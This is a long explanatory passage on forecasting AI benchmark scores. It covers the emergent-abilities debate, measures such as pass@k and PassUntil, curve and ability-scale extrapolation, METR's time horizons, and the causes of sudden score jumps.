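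### The debate on emergent abilities

Much of what we know about hidden progress comes from the dispute over emergent abilities, which appear only in larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of examples, many from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 scored close to zero at small sizes and improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10^22 arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation clearly did.

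The Word in Context benchmark shows the risk of explaining a flat score too quickly. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural change they had proposed.

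The model size at which an ability appears can vary. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggests that scoring rules may hide gradual progress. It reports the models' cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer, on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved even at model sizes where the ordinary score was flat, but it didn't predict the size at which the score would start to rise. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that missing partial credit is the whole explanation. Scores rose sharply on classification tasks too, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

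In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps come mostly from the scoring rule. They had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers rose suddenly with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth.

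They also tested the models on many more problems and found that even the smallest one gave exact answers more often than chance, so part of the flat stretch was sampling error. To explain the rest, they used the same formula as in the ten-step example. They acknowledge that its independence assumption is false, though the formula reproduces the shape of the curves.

Their evidence outside arithmetic is weaker. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. But a high share would be expected if most of the tests use those two rules anyway. They also showed that LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the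 right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

The Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence averages 1.5. A model that gives each option a 25% probability gets 0.75, although it knows just as little. Du and colleagues found something like this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the 2024 study that tested smoother measures on MMLU and C-Eval. The Brier score fell while accuracy was still at the level of guessing, but the score was no better than 0.75.

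Du and colleagues found that performance on eight of their 12 tests improved from the start as the models' loss on their training text fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of math word problems), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Smoother measures didn't remove the threshold on the exams, so some scores seem to stay flat without any visible underlying progress. The 2.2 threshold doesn't transfer directly to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

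Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explained why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict. They examined five families of models on 12 benchmarks, question by question. On ARC Challenge, a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI, they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of the questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. That share fell to 40% when they measured the probability relative to the listed options alone, and it was lower still for accuracy.

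Accuracy is harder to predict than the probability of the right answer because it also depends on the probability of each wrong option. Suppose a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 6% instead of 2%, but the most likely wrong option rises from 1% to 9%. The model's answer changes from right to wrong, even though the right answer has become more probable. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and it was little easier to predict than accuracy.

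*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection to changing the measure. People usually care about exact answers, and a smooth curve on another measure doesn't explain why the number of exact answers suddenly rose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes Lu and colleagues' argument that the abilities aren't really new because they combine memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. That may be right, but it concerns what to call the abilities and doesn't help predict when a score will rise.

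The two sides disagree less than it seems. The 2023 argument is convincing for arithmetic with long answers, where both the scoring rule and the small tests hid steady gains, but much less so for multiple-choice exams. Even where progress is smooth, a forecaster has to know the right measure in advance, and researchers mostly found the smooth curves in this debate by looking back at rises that had already happened.

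### Luck in training

More recent work suggests that some sudden rises depend on chance during training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks doing well and others failing almost completely.

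If you train one network at each size, as most studies do, the curve can be smooth or sudden depending on the random seeds. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful networks rose more gradually, and the first successes came at sizes where most networks still failed. The networks still split into successes and failures under a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split.

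Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values and retrained it on different mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near 0%. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and the other reached 25% or more. With over 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. Since 25% is the guessing rate, much of this jump came from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached the guessing rate with the 10% mixture.

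*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds a possible mechanism. It examined models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random starting points for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task required. These patterns determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on.

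This means that one model's zero is weak evidence about the next model, even if the two are similar in size and training. A single success may also partly reflect a lucky training run. No one knows how much luck matters for frontier models, because repeating such a large training run dozens of times would cost far too much. For most tasks, frontier models may also be well past the size at which the outcome depends on luck, though probably not for the hardest ones.

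### Partial credit

Partial credit is the easiest of the finer measures to ask for, and it is most useful when a task has many steps of similar difficulty. In the ten-step example, the share of correct steps rises from 50% to 70% while the score stays under 3%. A forecaster can see that progress with far fewer tasks, because each task provides ten results instead of one.

Partial credit misleads when most of it comes from the easy parts. The model with nine easy steps and one hard step gets 89% partial credit but solves only 2.7% of the tasks. If the steps were equally hard, the same partial credit would imply a score of about 33%. Partial credit in arithmetic has the same weakness, since a model can get the last digit of a sum right without knowing how to carry. It therefore helps to ask for the success rate on each step. If every model fails at the same step, the average is of little use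 for predicting when the score will rise.

### The probability of the right answer

The probability a model gives to the correct answer can show improvement long before the model produces that answer. If the probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, a test that records only the model's first choice shows zero both times, but the log-odds increase by 4.6.

This measure works best when there is one short correct answer. A proof or a program can take many correct forms, so the probability of one reference solution understates the chance of success. Hu and colleagues point out that even a short answer can be split into tokens in several ways. Reasoning models complicate the measure further, because the probability of the final answer depends on the chain of thought before it. A forecaster also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies may not provide.

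On multiple-choice tests, it is safer to record the probabilities of all the options than that of the right answer alone. The right answer's probability may rise only because the model has learned to reply with one of the listed letters. If there are four options and the right one still gets 25% of their combined probability, the model is still guessing.

### Success within k attempts

Letting a model try each task several times needs no access to its internal workings. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then:

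pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, so testers make n attempts, count the c successes and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and k can be at most n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, pass@10 is 19.1%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

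Pass@k is most useful for showing whether a low score is spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. For example, two models could both score 2% with one attempt, one because it has a 2% chance of solving each task and the other because it always solves the same 2% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per task | 2% chance on every task | Same 2% of tasks every time |
|---|---|---|
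| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 2% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 2% |

The first model can already find a solution to almost every task and needs to become more reliable. The second lacks something that the other 98% of tasks require. Both get the same ordinary score. Minerva's middle-sized version was more like the first model, since it solved about three times as many MATH problems with 256 attempts at each as with one.

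On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra looks more like the second model. It made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved, which puts its average chance of success per attempt on them below about 2%. But it made fewer than three attempts per problem, which is too few to tell much about any particular one.

Pass@k is misleading when a model can succeed by guessing. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time. Pass@k can also exaggerate what a model can do in practice, because someone or something still has to pick out the correct attempt. Lean checks proofs and test cases can check programs, but a numerical answer to a new problem has no such check.

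### PassUntil

When the success rate is very low, testers don't know in advance how many attempts they will need. PassUntil, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, keeps sampling until a model has succeeded r times and then divides by the total number of attempts, K:

PU = r / K

They sampled until they had r successes, with r set to 1 or 2, or until they reached a maximum of about 100,000 attempts. Stopping at the first success and estimating the rate as 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, gives too high an estimate on average, because a lucky early success raises it so much. For a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%. When r is at least 2, estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

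Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. On tasks where an ordinary test would have given the small ones zero, PassUntil found success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which rose steadily with size. The rise followed a simple formula:

PU = exp(−c × N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants fitted to the data. They fitted one such curve for each problem in the programming test HumanEval, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and used the curves to predict the largest model's score. The prediction was 5.987% and the actual score was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%.

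That was the best of four such predictions. The others were off by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value, which is very good for scores this low. But the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, so each prediction was a short extrapolation. All the models in a series also shared the same design and mixture of training data, which is never true of successive record holders on a benchmark.

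The formula failed on eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns. On five, success rates accelerated relative to the formula, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one eventually taking over, but they call their test of this idea superficial. They also prove that needing several steps can't explain the speed-up, because if each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then slows improvement on the whole task.

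PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small success rates it is meant to detect. Guessing can also affect other tasks. Hu and colleagues removed film titles that are common words, such as "It", from a task that asked for a title from a row of emojis, since a model might produce them by accident. PassUntil can also be expensive. A thousand attempts at a short programming problem are cheap, but a thousand attempts at one conjecture could cost $300,000 at FrontierMath Erdős's limit of $300 an attempt.

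### Reading the attempts themselves

When repeated attempts are too expensive, a forecaster can still look at how a model worked on each task. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically for scores near zero, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested it for scores near the maximum. In each comparison, a language model read the full transcripts of two models solving the same easy task and judged which model was more capable. Combined with the known abilities of older models, these judgments predicted how well new models would do on harder tasks. The error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the scores.

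The baseline was easy to beat, since it assumed that each new model would be only as good as the average model of the previous half-year. In mathematics and science, the method still failed to beat it in four of ten periods. Judges working from late-2024 models also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Someone reading transcripts of failed attempts might see a familiar kind of model getting closer to a solution, but could easily miss the arrival of a new kind.

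## Extrapolating a score: curves over time and ability scales shared across tests

Once a test has a few scores above zero, the simplest forecast is to fit a curve to them and extend it. Early scores rarely show which kind of curve to use, and the choice can change the forecast by years. Ability scales reduce this problem by using models' results on many other tests, but they introduce other errors.

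### Two early scores, many curves

Suppose the best score on a test is 1% in year 0 and 2% in year 1. A straight line passes through both points, and so does a logistic curve with any ceiling above 2%. A third option is the Gompertz curve, which is also S-shaped but lopsided, with a long, slow approach to its ceiling:

score = L × exp(−b × exp(−c × t))

Here L is the ceiling, t is time in years, and b and c set the starting level and the pace. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, while a Gompertz curve is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling.

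| Curve | Ceiling | Year 5 | Year 10 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | – | 6% | 11% | Year 49 |
| Gompertz | 100% | 13% | 41% | Year 11.6 |
| Logistic | 100% | 25% | 92% | Year 6.5 |
| Logistic | 60% | 22% | 57% | Year 8.0 |
| Logistic | 30% | 17% | 29% | Never |

All five curves fit the two scores exactly. The assumed ceiling makes little difference to the logistic forecasts at first, but by year 10 they differ by more than 60 points. Faulty tasks can impose a low ceiling without anyone knowing, as they probably did on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4.

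A third score, in year 2, is not enough to tell which curve is right. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts 4.0% and the Gompertz curve predicts 3.6%. On a test of 1,000 tasks, that is 40 correct answers against 36, and chance typically shifts such a count by about six. The two curves separate clearly only from about year 3, when they predict 7.7% and 5.9%.

Luck also affects the slope. Suppose the test has 1,000 tasks, so the first two scores are 10 and 20 correct answers. True success rates of 0.8% and 2.4% could easily produce those counts, and so could rates of 1.3% and 1.6%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the first pair reaches 50% after 4.3 years and the second after 20.5 years.

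### What fits to past scores show

Even a complete history of scores often doesn't show which curve is right. Krakauer fitted curves to the frontier scores of five benchmarks and compared the curves by AIC, a number that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra adjustable parameter in the formula, so lower values are better.

| Benchmark | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
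| MMLU | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The logistic and Gompertz curves never differ by more than 1.3 points, so the evidence for one is less than twice as strong as the evidence for the other. In the two-score example, switching between these curves moved the 50% date by five years.

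The 7.5-point gap for MATH looks too large. A long enough S-curve can match a straight line almost perfectly, and under the usual formula its two extra adjustable quantities add a penalty of only four points. The fitting program may have missed the best S-curves, or Krakauer may have used a stricter penalty. Either way, these fits describe scores that were already known, so they don't test how well any curve forecasts.

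David Owen studied prediction more directly in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues, he found that scores were moderately predictable from the amount of computation used in training, but were especially hard to forecast before they reached the steep part of a test's curve.

Ho and colleagues compared the logistic formula with a "clipped line", which stays at zero until a model reaches a certain ability and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The two fitted 38 benchmarks about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. But under the logistic formula, a score of 0.5% carries information about how far away the rise is, while under the clipped line every model below the threshold scores zero, however close it is.

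### One scale for many tests

An ability scale tries to get around the flat stretch by measuring progress on tests where the scores are still moving. Ho and colleagues' version adds a slope to the basic logistic formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one unknown number, its ability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope. The fitting program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large estimates.

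Benchmarks can be placed on a shared scale because some models have been tested on several of them. If a model did well on an easy benchmark and poorly on a hard one, its two scores help place those benchmarks relative to each other. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models add too little overlap.

The formula has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65.

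The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general index, uses the same method with more recent data. Its units differ, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The estimated growth of frontier ability doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, close to the main estimate of 0.55. They also checked whether companies' models do unusually well on the benchmarks that companies like to report. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, which is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

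A single ability score doesn't fully predict how a model will do on each benchmark, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. A company that concentrates on one kind of task can therefore produce a jump that couldn't be predicted from the general scale.

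The scale may also be getting less reliable. Krakauer found that a single factor could explain 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from after September 2024. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence at most, but we would expect such a drop if reasoning models improved faster at mathematics than at recalling facts.

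### Placing a new test on the scale

Suppose a new test is so hard that o1 scores 1% and GPT-5 scores 3%. Their abilities are 0.37 units apart and their scores are 1.12 apart in log-odds, so the slope is 1.12/0.37, or about 3.0. GPT-5's score is 3.48 log-odds units below 50%, so the test's difficulty is 3.48/3.0, or about 1.15 units, above GPT-5's ability. At 0.689 units a year, the pace since April 2024, the frontier score would reach 50% after about 1.7 years.

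The estimate depends heavily on a few answers. In the next table, o1's score stays at 1% and GPT-5's changes by one point. The last column uses a fixed slope of 3 instead of estimating it from the two scores.

| GPT-5's score | Estimated slope | Difficulty | Years to 50% | Years to 50% if slope is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4% | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

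A forecaster can fix the slope by taking it from an older test with similar tasks, which shrinks the range from almost two years to about four months. That slope can be wrong, though. With a slope of 2 and a score of 3%, the wait is 2.5 years.

Doing this calculation by hand is better than taking a hard new test's difficulty from the general fit. Ho and colleagues suspect their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well on them and most results lie on the flat part of the curve.

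The program's error measure probably contributes. It uses raw scores, so predicting 0.1% when the true score is 3% adds only about 0.0008 to the squared error. The average squared error across the dataset is about 0.01, equivalent to missing by 10 percentage points. Treating a very hard test as an impossible one therefore barely increases the error. In log-odds, however, the gap between 0.1% and 3% is 3.4 units, which may be years of progress.

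Ho and colleagues' forecast from September 2024 was too low by roughly 0.43 units, though they call it only slightly too low. The most capable model in their published list before that date was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81 in June 2024. At the pace before the break in April 2024, the frontier would have reached about 2.22 by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out at 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a miss of that size means forecasting 25% for a model that scores 55%. Including the sparse data from before 2023 made the forecast even lower.

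Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a test's own scores may be better if the test depends on skills that a single ability number captures poorly. The shared scale is most useful early on, when the test's own scores show almost no trend.

### Forecasting from training compute

Another approach tracks scores against the compute used to train a model instead of against time. This is attractive for forecasting because companies can plan their compute in advance. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used existing models instead of training a new series. According to Ho and colleagues, the study reduced many benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities. Within a family of similar models, each ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

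Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of training compute. They collected results for about 7,000 models, most of them openly available, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted an S-curve that should lie above 98% of models' scores:

boundary = floor + height / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log₁₀ compute)))

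They divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period, and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the error was within two percentage points.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures how many models score above the boundary, which should be 2%, and not how far the predicted scores miss. An error of up to two points means the share of newer models above the boundary could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. Zhang and colleagues also tested only amounts of computation that appeared in both periods, so the result is weak evidence about models larger than any before.

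The exceptions are more informative for someone expecting a jump. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, newer models kept scoring above the old boundary at the same training compute. They also did so on IFEval, a test of following instructions, though less so. Training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning, also adds most to the score on these two tests. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, models were already close to the boundary before this further training.

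A forecast from training compute is therefore most reliable on tests of knowledge and least reliable on tests of reasoning, where most of the recent jumps happened. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training method would show up as many models scoring above the boundary in the next period, but by then the forecast would already have failed.

### How long it takes to notice a break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This closely matches the 1.95-fold acceleration that Ho and colleagues found, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the index uses their method and much of the same data.

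In Ho and colleagues' simulations, with moderate noise and every model affected, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress after two to three months. But its false alarm rate averaged 38% and reached 54% under some conditions. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method always caught it, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time at the average false alarm rate.

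The method was slower on the real data. Ho and colleagues counted an acceleration as detected only if the pace at least doubled, and a factor of 1.95 falls just short. By that rule, the method had still not detected the acceleration in October 2025, about 18 months after the break.

In its 2026 report, Epoch AI used a stricter procedure. It fitted each of eight curves to the data up to a cut-off date, measured the curve's error in predicting later results, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test. The main comparison used predictions six months ahead.

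Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on most measures, but nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before the first ones appeared. Several curves that bend steadily upwards also did well on individual measures, so the report did not establish a precise growth rate. The eight candidates range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, so good predictions six months ahead are little help in choosing a curve for the next five years.

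A possible second break shows the same difficulty. METR spent almost three months inside Anthropic in 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The size of the change remained very uncertain even with a year of data, much of it private.

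Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the public models alone could support a different account, with a one-time step at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

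For the new test in the earlier example, the frontier score reaches 50% after 1.7 years at the faster pace and after 3.3 years at the pace before April 2024. When the first signs of a break in the trend appear, a forecaster can do better by giving some weight to both dates than by keeping the later one until the evidence is conclusive.

### METR's time horizon

METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take people. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers first time human experts on tasks that last from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

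The formula is a close relative of Ho and colleagues':

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (ln horizon − ln task time)))

The logarithm of the horizon serves as ability, and the logarithm of the human time serves as difficulty. The slope s measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the model should succeed about 22% of the time on tasks that take people 40 hours.

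The two scales largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their ability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Their conversion from ability to horizon gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 46 minutes for o1 (December 2024).

The horizon has grown exponentially, and the doubling time has shortened. Ho and colleagues report that METR's original analysis found a possible change in 2024, from a doubling every seven months to one every four. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with each other. Going from 46 minutes in December 2024 to 40 hours in September 2026 takes 5.7 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

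METR's time-horizon scale has a ceiling, much like any benchmark's. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of about 16 hours, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes as a noisy result at the upper edge of the measurable range. Estimates of longer horizons depend on the few longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

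Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's response on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which METR has only estimates of how long people would take. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

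ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated these horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

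An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by four to five months. The doubling time could still be affected if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

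Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The forum post *General capability* makes the more general complaint that no measure of AI ability has equal steps.

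According to Ho and colleagues' conversion, frontier models crossed most of that easy stretch between March 2023 and December 2024, so part of the growth in those years may come from the scale. But the easy stretch can't explain why horizons kept doubling at least as fast after they passed half an hour.

Human time is a poor measure of difficulty for tests unlike METR's, which consist mainly of software and reasoning tasks. People take about five minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The conversion gives o3 a time horizon of about 108 minutes. Assuming o3 has the same slope as Opus 4.5, it should have solved about 86% of the puzzles, but it solved about 3%.

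The scale would also have underpredicted how fast some scores rose. A doubling every four months adds 1.2 log-odds units a year at Opus 4.5's slope of 0.6, and 2.1 at Mythos Preview's slope of about 1. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by an average of about 3.6 units a year up to May 2026, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by more than one unit a month that summer.

### Naam's objection: benchmarks against real research

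In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam accepts that horizons have grown quickly on METR's tasks but denies that they describe real work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well AI handles their internal research tasks. At 80% success, he estimates the real horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

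Some of the gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, which alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. His benchmark horizons were also predicted from a general index rather than measured, so they include conversion error.

The claim about slow growth depends on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for two ranges of task length, enough for a rough calculation.

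| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

If METR's formula holds and typical tasks lie near the middle of each range, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to about 133 in October, doubling every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon, calculated the same way, barely grew, from about 13 minutes to about 16, which is close to Naam's figure. OpenAI's agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and widened the gap between the two horizons.

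This weakens Naam's argument that real progress is far slower than the charts suggest, but not his argument about the level of ability. A 50% horizon of 133 minutes is still about one-eighteenth of the work week reported for METR's tasks. Different definitions of human time might explain up to a factor of ten of that gap, and the messiness of real work plausibly explains much of the rest. OpenAI found that success varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run its models.

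The OpenAI figures have their own bias, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they assign harder work as the agents improve, measured success rises more slowly than ability. A benchmark's tasks stay the same, which makes its trend easier to extrapolate.

Naam's objection matters to a forecast of a benchmark score only to the extent that the test resembles everyday research. A forecast for FrontierMath can be correct even if the models that reach the predicted score are still unreliable in everyday research. METR's horizon would probably give too high a forecast for a test with unclear instructions and results that no program can check.

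## Estimating the chance of a jump: causes and early signs

A fitted curve extends the past trend, but the largest jumps came when something new happened. To allow for this, a forecaster can ask what might change, look for signs that the change is close, and estimate its probability.

### Five causes and what shows beforehand

| Cause | Visible beforehand | How fast it acted |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | A first, weaker model that uses it | Three months from o1 to o3-preview |
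| More test-time compute | Scores at several budgets | Immediately: 12 points for o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Better tools or harness | Gains on public tasks | Within weeks: 23 points for Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Developers start to work on the test | Scores in launch announcements, contest entries | Nine months from 3% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2, with other causes at work too |
| Contamination | Whether the tasks are public, who holds the answers | No case with a measured effect |

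New training methods are the hardest of these to foresee. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can reliably master a field if the training text covers it well and a program can check the results. A test that meets both conditions is a good candidate for a jump from new training methods, even if scores are near zero. But Chollet and colleagues drew this rule from past successes, and it would have helped little with ARC-AGI-3. Hardly any material in that format existed at launch, yet the best score reached 30% four months later.

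A single missing tool can hold scores down. When Epoch AI pooled its FrontierMath results in October 2025, 14 of the 290 problems had been solved only by ChatGPT Agent, the one system in the pool that could search the web. If a test's usual harness lacks an obvious tool, forecasters can expect a quick gain when someone adds it.

Developers' attention to a benchmark is easy to observe, but it is weak evidence that scores will jump. In 2025, four leading companies reported ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation, paper submissions to the ARC Prize contest rose from 47 to 90, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72% to 81% that year, even though Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise it. A lack of published scores is also weak evidence that a jump won't happen. Many forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high scores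 on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but the best score rose from 35% to 82% within the year.

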